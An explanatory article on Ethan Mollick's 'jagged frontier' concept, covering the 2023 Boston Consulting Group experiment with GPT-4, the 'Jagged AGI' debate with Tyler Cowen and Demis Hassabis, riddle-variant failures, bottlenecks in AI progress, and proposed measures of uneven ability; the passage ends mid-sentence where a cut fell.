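# Ethan Mollick's "jagged frontier" and the "Jagged AGI" post

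## What is the jagged frontier, and where did the idea come from?

The jagged frontier is the boundary between the tasks an AI system does well and the tasks it does badly. It is jagged because it does not match how hard people find those tasks. A system can succeed at something that takes a person years to learn and fail at something a child can do. Ethan Mollick and eight co-authors introduced the term in September 2023, in a working paper about an experiment with management consultants.

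Mollick teaches management at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, where he studies how AI changes work and education and directs the Generative AI Labs. He also writes One Useful Thing, a newsletter in which he tries new AI models on his own work and describes how they did. Most of the idea's later development took place in that newsletter, including an April 2025 post in which he applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI) under the phrase "Jagged AGI". AGI means AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, though definitions differ on which people and which tasks.

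### A map with a wall on it

Mollick (2026) explains the frontier with a map in his book *Co-Existence*, published that October. Each task is a point on the map, and its distance from the centre shows how hard it is for a person. A wall runs around the centre. AI does well at tasks inside the wall and badly at tasks outside it. If the same tasks were hard for AI and for people, the wall would be a circle, and anyone could predict whether AI could do a task from how hard it is for a person. The actual wall bulges far enough in one direction to include winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but elsewhere it is so close to the centre that reliably counting the objects in a picture falls outside it.

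"Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier", a September 2023 post on One Useful Thing, has an earlier version of the picture, in which the wall is the invisible wall of a fortress. Mollick compared two writing tasks that seem about equally hard, a sonnet and a poem of exactly 50 words. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, wrote good sonnets but kept missing the word count. Mollick attributed this to the way language models handle text as tokens, which are chunks that don't always match whole words.

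The frontier's invisibility matters at least as much as its unevenness. If people could see the frontier, they would give AI the tasks it can do, keep the rest, and lose little. Problems arise when users have to guess which tasks AI can do and base their guesses on how hard the tasks are for humans.

MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* defines the frontier in terms of AI's strengths and weaknesses relative to human performance, which change over time. Jaggedness, the degree to which a system's ability varies from task to task, therefore depends partly on how difficulty is measured. If tasks were ranked by how hard GPT-4 found them, GPT-4's frontier would be smooth and human ability would look jagged. That ranking wouldn't help someone deciding what to delegate, because people judge a task's difficulty by how hard it is for humans.

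Mollick shares credit for the term with his co-authors. When the host of Sana's *A case for friction, mentorship, and experimentation in the AI era*, a 2026 podcast interview, credited him with coining it, he pointed to them. Ten months after the paper, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced a similar term, "jagged intelligence". O'Toole (2026) reconstructed the exchange in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. On 25 July 2024 Karpathy posted the phrase as his own term for models that solve complex maths problems but get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper. Karpathy agreed that it was the same idea and wondered whether he had come across it before. O'Toole concludes that the paper probably inspired the phrase, which goes slightly further than Karpathy did.

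### The experiment at Boston Consulting Group

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) measured how AI affects the work of highly skilled professionals. They worked with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consultancy. The study was completed by 758 BCG consultants, about 7% of those in non-managerial roles. They had reason to try hard because taking part counted towards their annual bonus, and the committee that oversees their careers would hear who had done best.

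There were two separate experiments, with 385 people in one and 373 in the other. Everyone first did a task without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person. Then came a second, similar task under one of three conditions, which the researchers assigned at random:

- no AI;
- GPT-4, as it stood at the end of April 2023;
- GPT-4 plus an overview of how to prompt it, with videos and documents.

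The first experiment tested work inside the frontier, which the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well. Consultants had 90 minutes to complete 18 tasks that took a new shoe for a neglected market from idea to launch. The tasks included proposing ten ideas, segmenting the market, drafting a press release, and writing an inspirational memo to employees. An executive from a large footwear company confirmed that the tasks covered the company's own process. Two human graders scored each answer.

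For the second experiment, the researchers built a task outside the frontier, based on the kind of business case that BCG uses in job interviews. Consultants used a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but a careful reader would find details in the interviews that changed how to interpret the figures and pointed to a different brand. Given the same material and instructions, GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion. The researchers needed several attempts to find such a case.

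| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with prompting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside the frontier** | | | |
| Share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | about 91% | about 93% |
| Quality, by human graders | 4.1 points | 38% higher | 42.5% higher |
| Time to reach the last task | baseline | 27.6% shorter | 22.5% shorter |
| **Outside the frontier** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70% | 60% |
| Time spent | baseline | 18% shorter | 30% shorter |
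| Quality of the written advice | baseline | 17.9% higher | 25.1% higher |

On tasks inside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 (both AI groups combined) completed 12.2% more tasks than those without AI, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that were more than 40% better in quality. On the task outside the frontier, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

The size of the quality gain depends a good deal on who graded the answers. When the researchers had GPT-4 score the same answers, the gain shrank to between 17% and 19%, partly because GPT-4 graded the people who had worked without it more generously. The evidence that AI improved quality is much firmer, since it did so in all 108 regressions, which covered every question and both kinds of grader.

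Weaker performers improved more with AI. Consultants in the bottom half on the baseline task improved on their own earlier scores by 43%, and those in the top half by 17%. Mollick called this skill levelling. The levelling may well be real, but these figures likely overstate it. Some of the gap would probably have appeared without AI, because people who score low or high on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next.

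Using GPT-4 also had a drawback on tasks inside the frontier. The ideas that consultants produced with it were individually better but more alike.

The last row of the table is the most troubling. On the task outside the frontier, graders preferred the written advice of consultants who had used GPT-4, even among those whose recommendations were wrong. A chief executive would have found a wrong memo more persuasive if it had been written with GPT-4. If the researchers had graded only the writing, they would have counted this task as another success for AI.

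The prompting guidance raised quality a little on tasks inside the frontier. Outside it, people who received the guidance did worse than those who had GPT-4 alone, with 60% correct against 70%, although that difference is only weakly significant. The researchers noticed that on the inside tasks, the guidance led people to paste in more of GPT-4's output unchanged, and that doing so was associated with higher scores. If people did the same in the brand case, it would explain the drop, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

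### What one outside task can and cannot show

The researchers assigned access to GPT-4 at random, so the differences between groups are effects of having it. They also registered their design and main analyses in advance, which limits how much they could pick flattering results. The experiment therefore supports the fairly strong claim that the same model, used by the same kind of professional in the same season, helped a lot on one realistic task and did harm on another that the researchers meant to be about as complex.

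The study does not show where the frontier ran, because the researchers chose the tasks on both sides beforehand. Only one task was outside the frontier, and they had adjusted it until GPT-4 failed. Nobody can estimate from this how much of a consultant's ordinary week lay outside. It might have been a tenth or a half. The researchers acknowledged that such a task was hard to design because GPT-4 was so capable, which suggests that the share was small, at least for self-contained written problems.

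The experiment also compared people using AI with people working without it, but did not compare GPT-4 alone with a person. The 19-point drop therefore reflects both GPT-4's error and the consultants' willingness to accept it. A more skeptical group using the same tool could have shown no drop.

BCG collected the data and passed it to the researchers. The journal version by Dell'Acqua and colleagues lists nine authors, three of them from BCG's research institute. The peer-reviewed journal *Organization Science* published that version in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

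By then the scores were out of date, because they describe GPT-4 in the spring of 2023. They don't predict how a current model would do on either task, but the pattern has lasted. AI greatly improves the results on some tasks and makes the results worse on others that look much the same from outside, and users can't tell which is which from how the AI responds.

### Centaurs, cyborgs and people asleep at the wheel

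In his September 2023 post, Mollick called the loss on the outside task "falling asleep at the wheel". The phrase came from a separate experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the lead author of the BCG paper, on recruiters who used AI to help judge applicants. Those with a high-quality AI grew careless, missed some brilliant candidates, and made worse decisions than recruiters with a poorer AI or none. When a tool is nearly always right, people have little incentive to check it, so they stop. Over-reliance can therefore get worse as AI improves.

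Some consultants used GPT-4 on the brand case and still got it right. The researchers studied how they worked and described two approaches. *Centaurs* divide the work clearly between themselves and AI. Mollick does this with statistics, choosing the technique himself and letting AI draw the graphs. *Cyborgs* mix their work with AI's more closely, for instance by starting a sentence and having AI finish it, which Mollick suggested for writing. He presented both approaches as ways to get the benefits of AI without the harm.

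That advice went further than the evidence supported. The researchers had drawn the two types from people who succeeded, and without knowing how many of the people who failed had also worked like cyborgs, nobody could tell whether the approach helped. A later study by several of the same researchers classified all its participants, whether or not they succeeded. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that the study followed 244 BCG consultants with access to GPT-4 as they recommended one of three brands for investment, again from interview notes and business data. About 60% were cyborgs and 14% were centaurs. The other 27% were a third type, *self-automators*, who handed nearly the whole job to AI.

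Centaurs were the most accurate of the three groups. They were as persuasive as the cyborgs and more persuasive than the self-automators. They also added to their knowledge of the business by asking AI narrow questions, such as the formula for compound annual growth. Cyborgs mainly became better at using AI, and self-automators gained no skills. Mollick had recommended both the centaur and cyborg approaches, but cyborgs were less accurate than centaurs and far more common.

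Even this isn't enough reason to train everyone as a centaur. The consultants chose their own way of working, and someone who already knows which questions to ask may be more likely both to work like a centaur and to get the answer right anyway.

### A frontier that moves

Mollick stressed from the start that the frontier was expanding, and in July 2024 he turned to what people should do about that. His One Useful Thing post *Gradually, then Suddenly* argued that a technology can improve steadily while its usefulness increases in jumps. Digital cameras were a niche product until their resolution roughly matched a Polaroid's, and within a couple of years they dominated the market. AI crosses a separate threshold for each kind of task, and most of these crossings go unnoticed.

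Earlier that year, Mollick had asked GPT-4 to turn the data in an old PDF into graphs, and it produced nonsense. Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the job almost without fault.

Published scores might not reveal such a change. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks for scoring and comparing AI models, and those two models were about level on many benchmarks. But Mollick gave three leading models Gertrude's speech on the death of Ophelia in *Hamlet* and asked for the other name it refers to. Only Claude 3.5 picked up the hint at an obscene flower name that Gertrude leaves unspoken. One question put to three models is only an anecdote, but it shows the kind of difference that an average score can hide.

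Mollick advised people and organisations to keep an "impossibility list" of tasks they have tried with AI that it either definitely cannot do yet or can almost do. They would then retry these tasks each time a new model comes out. His example at the time was writing a satisfying puzzle or mystery.

The list takes little effort to keep, and it corrects the common mistake of trying AI once, seeing it fail and never going back. But it only includes failures that somebody has noticed, so a consultant who accepted GPT-4's wrong choice of brand in 2023 would not have added it.

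Two years later, some famous weak spots had gone. In the 2026 interview with Sana, Mollick gave counting the letters in a word and Olympiad mathematics as examples, and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. He thought AI's long fiction was still bad, full of clichés and short on plot. He said the newest models could turn a folder of messy files from a decade of his research into a pretty good PhD-level thesis, though they lacked imagination in choosing a topic. These are one heavy user's impressions, with no control group, but they fit the uneven pattern of the 2023 results, at a much higher level of ability.

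The way people worked with AI had changed more. The BCG consultants typed a request, read the reply and decided what to do with it. By 2026 Mollick was describing a shift to *agents*, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, sometimes for hours, and choose their own actions and tools. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that a single workflow can contain tasks on both sides of the frontier. A centaur sorts those tasks one at a time, but someone who gives the whole workflow to an agent has to sort them all before seeing any of the work.

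## What did the April 2025 post "On Jagged AGI" argue, and does the argument hold?

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3, an agent that could take on a whole workflow of this kind, searching the web and writing code as it went. The release started an argument about whether AGI had arrived. Four days later, Mollick joined the argument with *On Jagged AGI*, a One Useful Thing post that also covered Google's new Gemini 2.5 Pro.

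Mollick began by arguing that AI's abilities are hard to measure. The existing tests of intelligence, creativity and empathy were designed for people, and were never very good even at measuring them. An AI's score can also change a lot with the wording of the questions, as he and his colleagues had recently found. A new paper had reported that AI passes the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to convince someone in a text conversation that it is a person, but Mollick thought nobody really knew what that meant.

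AGI is even harder to test for, because people don't agree on whether it has to match an expert or an average person, how many tasks it has to master, or which kinds.

### Cowen's claim and Mollick's demonstrations

On the day o3 was released, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025) that he seriously thought o3 was AGI. He offered no definition of AGI, but told readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

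In his follow-up, *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), he gave examples of questions he had asked o3, such as why Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, why David Burliuk's early paintings cost more than his late ones, and how Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He wrote that even human experts have trouble with these questions, and he had talked to the man at the centre of the Burliuk market. He admitted that o3 made mistakes and that simple questions could trick it, and he didn't mind if other people refused to call it AGI.

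Some people did refuse. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called the argument "half-assed". A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* that the 3% score refuted Cowen conclusively. ARC-AGI-2 is meant to measure how well models handle new problems that they can't solve from memory. The contributor also held that even a human-level score wouldn't show that a model was AGI. The two claims are consistent, because passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. But the argument assumes that an AGI can't have a gap this large in its abilities, an assumption Cowen would not have accepted.

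Cowen's own test is weak for a different reason. His questions reward wide reading and fluent prose, and it is hard to mark an answer about Bolaño wrong. The graders in the BCG experiment liked well-written advice even when it recommended the wrong brand, so a reader's being impressed by an answer is weak evidence that it is right.

Mollick tried to show why someone might agree with Cowen. A little over a year earlier, he had asked GPT-4 for cheese shop marketing slogans for a book chapter. He now gave o3 a single prompt asking for 20 slogans, a choice of the best one, a financial and marketing plan, a logo and a mock-up website. o3 did all of this, including web research, in under two minutes. He also had o3 guess locations from photographs, which it did by zooming in on details and running searches. Then he uploaded a large spreadsheet about historical machine learning systems and told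 o3 to figure out what it was. o3 produced a statistical report with graphs, although he had to give some feedback to improve the PDF.

These examples demonstrate o3's range well, because the instructions were vague, the tasks had little in common, and o3 chose the steps itself. They are much weaker evidence of the quality of its work, since Mollick chose the tasks and reported no check of the financial plan or the statistics.

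Mollick also warned readers that the same prompts might fail for them, in which case they had "just encountered the jagged frontier". This is useful advice, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because both successes and failures can be counted as evidence of "Jagged AGI".

### The surgeon riddle

Mollick's counterexample was a riddle. In the original version, a car crash kills a father and injures his son. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, which people miss if they assume surgeons are men.

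In the altered version, a boy arrives at the emergency room after a car accident. The surgeon sees him and says, "I can operate on this boy!" The question is how this is possible. This version has no dead father and no family tie, so there is nothing to explain, but o3 answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

According to Mollick, the classic riddle appeared so often in o3's training data that the model gave the classic answer and failed, at least at first, to address the new question. He credited the idea of such variants to the statistician Colin Fraser and said Riley Goodside had expanded it.

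Several readers offered a more charitable explanation in the comments on One Useful Thing. People often type "can" when they mean "can't", and o3 may have corrected an apparent typo, as it does with misspellings. Two of these readers admitted that they had taken it for a typo too. One proposed to prove the explanation by misspelling nearly every word of the classic riddle and seeing whether the model still understood it. That would show that models can understand text with typos, which nobody disputed, but not that o3 was correcting one here.

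A single typing error also wouldn't explain o3's answer. If you change "can" back to "can't", the altered version still doesn't mention that the boy is the surgeon's son. o3 would have had to assume that the user had garbled the riddle and left out most of it.

A better test is a variant that couldn't be a typo. A model that is correcting errors should stop giving the classic answer when the text explicitly rules it out, while one that is reciting should still give it. One user of Le Chat, Mistral AI's chatbot, asked about an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" and can't operate on his son. Le Chat replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother. The programmer Simon Willison, posting as simonw (2025), asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the same question, and it began by calling it a riddle about assumptions on gender roles. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes similar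 results from Goodside.

These replies favour recitation. They come from other models, though, and a handful of replies can't settle what o3 did with Mollick's milder variant.

Larger studies found the same failure across many puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) used 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that models kept reproducing stock solutions that no longer fitted. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, using 30 riddles with a few words changed in each so that the plain answer was now correct. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the solver only has to count the days.

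| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine AI models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

This is a small example of the jagged frontier, because the models did poorly on the versions that people found easy. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

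That fits Mollick's explanation well, but it doesn't quite rule out the readers' explanation, because a model that has memorized a riddle may also be quicker to treat a change as a mistake. The study also probably overstates the problem for a model like o3, which reasons before it answers, because none of the nine models was using an extended reasoning mode. Even so, one of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled most of the altered riddles correctly.

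*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested a related defence, that models miss the trick because they treat the question as a normal one. The researchers first showed models either the original problem with its solution or a few other altered problems with theirs. Both generally improved scores on altered problems, so part of the failure comes from the lack of a warning, and models can often read the question properly once something alerts them. That would explain why, as one reader noticed, o3 corrected itself on a second try.

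Both explanations are probably partly right, but Mollick's accounts for more of the evidence. Proofreading would prevent the problem if o3 was only correcting a typing error, but not if it was reciting a memorized answer. In that case, even a carefully typed legal or medical question that differs from a textbook case in one decisive detail could get the textbook answer.

People make similar mistakes. *Deflating Deflationism* compares the failure to the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although the ark was Noah's.

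### What Mollick concluded

Mollick did not think the riddle cancelled out the demonstrations, since o3 could solve much harder brainteasers. He wrote "I really don't know" about whether o3 and Gemini 2.5 were AGI, and blamed the definitions. But he thought they could "be credibly seen as a form of 'Jagged AGI'". He explained that the models were superhuman "in enough areas to result in real changes to how we work and ...", but also "unreliable enough that human expertise is often needed" to tell which tasks they could handle.

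Mollick himself raised the objection that a calculator is also superhuman at some tasks and useless for others. He answered that AI shows general ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for. The word "general" therefore depends on that range, since being superhuman in some areas and weak in others wouldn't justify it alone. He gave no number for either half of that description, including how many superhuman areas would be enough.

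He then conceded that a good enough Jagged AGI might outdo people at everything, even the tasks it is weak at. For example, suppose people score 40 on every task in a set and an AI scores between 20 and 70. People are still better at the AI's weakest tasks. If each of the AI's scores then rises by 30 points, its abilities are as uneven as before, but its lowest score is now 50, so it beats people at every task.

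Jaggedness therefore won't protect human work permanently. The concession also implies that a system like that would no longer need human experts to find the tasks it fails at, so "Jagged AGI", as Mollick described it, can only be a temporary stage.

Cowen had argued that AGI is "not much of a social event" because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly. He didn't expect share prices to move much either. Mollick thought this might be right, because organisations change more slowly than technology and the effects of AI could take decades to show up in economic statistics. This first scenario assumes that AI is a normal technology and that its jaggedness never entirely goes away.

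In the second scenario, adoption is much faster than it was for earlier technologies, because nobody has to rebuild human systems first for agents that can navigate them by themselves. Mollick didn't choose between the two scenarios, and he left open the possibility that models would stop improving.

The two scenarios depend on jaggedness more than Mollick spelled out. One reason organisations need years to adopt AI is that their experts have to learn which tasks to trust it with. An agent can skip that stage only if it gets past its own weak spots without help. If the description of Jagged AGI is accurate, adoption will probably be slow in most work and faster where mistakes do little harm.

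### Can AGI be jagged?

For Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, "Jagged AGI" would be close to a contradiction. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025 (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), he said that an AGI would have to match all the cognitive functions of the brain, rather than be "a jagged intelligence" that is really good at some things and really flawed at others. He wanted consistency across the board and true invention.

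To test for consistency, he would try a system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do. He might also give a few hundred of the world's top experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw in it. To test for invention, he would give the system everything written up to 1900 and see whether it came up with relativity, as Einstein did.

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes Hassabis asking for the same consistency in January 2025, three months before Mollick's post, so he wasn't replying to Mollick. He repeated the point in December 2025 in Google DeepMind's *The future of intelligence*, where he described models that win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make trivial mistakes in logic. In October 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he had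 shortened his AGI forecast to within two to three years.

One of Mollick's readers raised a different objection, asking whether "Jagged AGI" was intellectually honest when the models didn't even meet the "watered down" definition attributed to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The reader considered this a fact, not a matter for debate. Mollick replied that it obviously was up for debate, and that Altman's definition set a very high bar compared with others. When he added that AI was already good enough to have a serious impact over time, even if it never improved, another reader pointed out that the locomotive had a serious impact too.

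The locomotive is a good objection. Many narrow machines have changed how people live, so impact can't be what makes a system general. Mollick's argument about calculators, which rests on range, is stronger.

The people in this debate mostly agree about what the models could do. Cowen admitted that simple questions could trick o3, and Hassabis said that current systems were really good at some things. They disagree about the word "general". If it means breadth, a system qualifies by doing a great many different things well, even if it fails a simple riddle. That failure is disqualifying if "general" means consistency, because it exposes a weakness that people don't have.

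Both readings have problems. Breadth needs a threshold, and Mollick didn't give one. Strict consistency would disqualify people too, as Fridman hinted when he told Hassabis that humans have obvious limits. Participants in *The Riddle Riddle* got about half of the genuine riddles wrong. Hassabis's standard works only if it means having no gaps where capable people have none. But a system could meet that standard and still be jagged if even its weakest abilities were above human level, which is the case Mollick conceded. So "jagged AGI" contradicts Hassabis's definition when it describes o3, but it wouldn't have to for every future system.

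Removing jaggedness may not be in workers' interest, either. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models an economy in which each problem has two parts, and AI is better than people at one and worse at the other. When AI improves at its stronger part, labour income rises. The effect of improving its weaker part depends on how people and AI work together. If each can contribute the part they are better at, labour income falls because human help is no longer needed. If one of them has to solve the whole problem alone, labour income can rise, provided AI is far enough ahead on its stronger part. This is theory without data, but it gives workers a reason to care which kind of general ability developers pursue.

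### The definition of November 2026

Nineteen months later, Mollick did choose a definition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked whether Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.2 was AGI, which he defined there as an AI "as good as most human experts" at "most intellectual tasks you can ...".

This definition answers two of the questions he had left open in 2025. It compares AI with experts rather than average people, and it requires AI to manage most tasks rather than all of them. He acknowledged that the definition leaves out a great deal of human work. It excludes anything that involves the physical world or dealing with other people, as well as most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. A system could be AGI by this definition and still be unable to do the job of a nurse or a sales manager.

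Even so, he called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, "or what I have called Jagged AGI". In 2025 he had used the label to call the models a kind of AGI without settling the definition, but in 2026 he used it to mean something just short of AGI. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026) quotes Mollick calling this a "phase" and wondering, a bit anxiously, how long it would last. Mollick had moved closer to Hassabis's position, since jaggedness was now his reason for not calling the model AGI.

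The jaggedness had changed as well. Mollick now meant that in many tasks there were still important areas where AI fell well behind people, rather than simple errors or hallucinations such as o3's answer to the riddle. When he had Fable rebuild a famous literature course, for example, its first version was accurate but joyless. A list of tasks that AI can and cannot do would have missed this weakness, because the AI did the rest of the task very well.

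His definition doesn't specify how to count such a case. "As good as most human experts" could refer to the average quality of the work, or it could require the AI to avoid failures that an expert would not make. If an AI beats the experts nine times out of ten but gets the tenth absurdly wrong, it meets the definition on the first reading but not on the second.

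## How should AI progress be judged if abilities grow unevenly?

An AI that performs well on average may still need supervision if it fails absurdly one time in ten. In December 2025, Mollick built an account of AI progress around this problem in *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing. He argued that even a little jaggedness can stop a very capable system from automating a task, because the weakest step, which he called a *bottleneck*, limits the whole process.

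One of Mollick's cases was a study of Cochrane reviews, which pool many medical studies to work out what the evidence supports. Researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 reviews in two days, and estimated that the same work would traditionally take about 12 work-years. The model screened over 146,000 citations, read the papers, extracted the data and ran the statistics, more accurately than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email a study's authors for unpublished data, as reviewers routinely do. Mollick concluded that a person who knows how science is done still has to handle these edge cases.

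He wrote that the two gaps make up less than 1% of the errors, which fits this conclusion badly. If so, something else caused the rest, and giving the model an email account would barely change its accuracy. The reviews may well need a human expert, but perhaps not mainly for the reason he gave.

Even if AI found ten times as many promising drugs, the rate of approval would limit how many reached patients. Researchers would still have to recruit patients, give them the drug and monitor them, and the US regulator still requires human review. A better model could help by picking candidates that fail less often, but it can't make a year-long trial take a week.

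### What one weak step costs

Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step fails. An AI succeeds at each of nine steps 99% of the time, and at the tenth 60% of the time. The chance that the whole job succeeds is 0.99⁹ × 0.60, or about 55%.

| | Average success per step | Whole job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nine steps at 99%, one at 60% | 95.1% | about 55% |
| Nine steps improve to 99.9% | 95.9% | about 59% |
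| Weak step improves to 95% | 98.6% | about 87% |

Removing nine-tenths of the errors from the strong steps adds less than five percentage points. Improving the weak step adds 32.

The calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently and that nobody corrects errors, though in practice someone often does. If a person catches each failure of the weak step and gives the AI one fresh attempt, that step succeeds 84% of the time and the whole job about 77%. A simple check at the right step can therefore improve the success rate more than a better model would.

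### Progress in lurches

The historian Thomas Hughes noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem, which he called a *reverse salient*. Mollick argued that AI laboratories concentrate on such problems, as they had with mathematics, and that progress comes in jumps because solving one problem makes a whole group of tasks possible.

Mollick's example was slide decks. AI models had been able to summarise a book accurately for over a year, but they had to present the summary by writing code that built a PowerPoint file, and the slides were rather dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, which combines a strong image generator with a language model that directs it and looks things up. Google's NotebookLM could now draw each slide as a single image, in whatever style he asked for, including 1980s punk. Users couldn't edit the slides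 yet, but the main obstacle was gone.

Mollick's advice was "don't watch the benchmarks. Watch the bottlenecks." This adds to his earlier impossibility list the idea that some failures matter far more than others because they hold up so much other work. The advice is good for someone who knows a process well but weaker for forecasting, because people can easily mistake one obstacle for the last one. Mollick noted that better slides won't replace consultants, who also have to win people over and understand unwritten rules.

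Identifying a bottleneck also isn't enough to predict when it will be overcome. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the advances AI still needs by size into ordinary engineering, breakthroughs like the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Laboratories can plan the ordinary engineering, but nobody can predict when a paradigm shift will happen.

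### Will AI outgrow its weak spots?

*The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, describes a sketch in which the writer Tomas Pueyo argues that jaggedness will eventually stop mattering. In the sketch, human ability is a fixed circle, and AI starts as a small, uneven blob inside it. The blob grows until it covers the circle and extends far beyond it. AI might still be worse at running a vending machine than at other things, but that would hardly matter if it ran one better than any person.

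Mollick had conceded in April 2025 that this could happen. In December he replied that the weak abilities have to grow too, and some may not. Language models don't permanently remember new tasks and learn from them, and he thought this might be harder to fix than researchers expect. He pointed to drawings by Colin Fraser that show AI as a spiky star whose points grow longer while the gaps between them remain. The last drawing shows human ability as a star too.

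The disagreement is partly about facts, so Mollick's list of weaknesses can serve as a test. He named memory, real-time learning, medical imaging and action in the physical world.

Memory had become less of an obstacle by September 2026. That month, Mollick (2026) wrote in *The Overhang* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 could reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance. He had Fable reconstruct the writer Umberto Eco's library in 3D from videos, photographs and two catalogues. It placed about 5,000 books among 27,000 shelf slots and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown. These are one user's projects, but they make it hard to argue that poor memory still prevents AI from doing long tasks.

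A model can keep track of a project without learning from it, though. Margondai, Rader and colleagues wrote in their July 2026 review, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, that deployed models still lacked human-like continual learning and tended to lose old abilities when developers trained them on new material. The work they cited for this claim dates from 2024, so it may miss recent progress. They also cited Stanford's annual survey of AI, the 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

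Medical imaging is harder to judge. Mollick named reading scans as a weakness of AI, but Margondai and colleagues describe a system that diagnosed cases, which is a different skill. It diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who weren't allowed to search online or consult colleagues.

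This record favours Mollick over the short run, especially on physical work. It doesn't refute Pueyo, whose claim was about where the growth ends.

### Measuring the shape

Mollick also cited scientists who had tried to map the shape of AI ability. His description matches *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) in the domains, the weakness in memory and the use of GPT-5. The paper defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test divides cognition into ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on human ability tests. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

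| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The growth is uneven, but not quite as Mollick described it. General knowledge, which he listed among the areas of rapid improvement, rose by only one point because GPT-4 already had most of the marks. Retrieval and speed also stayed flat, not just storage.

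The total depends heavily on the choice to add the domain scores. A model with full marks in everything except memory storage would score 90, which looks close to AGI. If the researchers had multiplied the scores, as in the ten-step example, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have scored zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that the psychological theory supplies the domains, but the weights and the rule for combining them are discretionary. Adding suits someone with many separate tasks, while multiplying is closer to a job that needs every ability at once.

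At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed measuring unevenness separately from overall ability. They first express the model's score on each task as a distance from the human average:

$$z_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of people's scores. The cap $C$, for example 3, stops one extreme result from swamping the rest. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of these values across all $N$ tasks, where $\bar z$ is their average:

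$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

A model that is better than people by the same amount at everything has a $J$ of 0, and so does one that is equally worse at everything. The researchers worked through an example with two versions of Google's Gemini:

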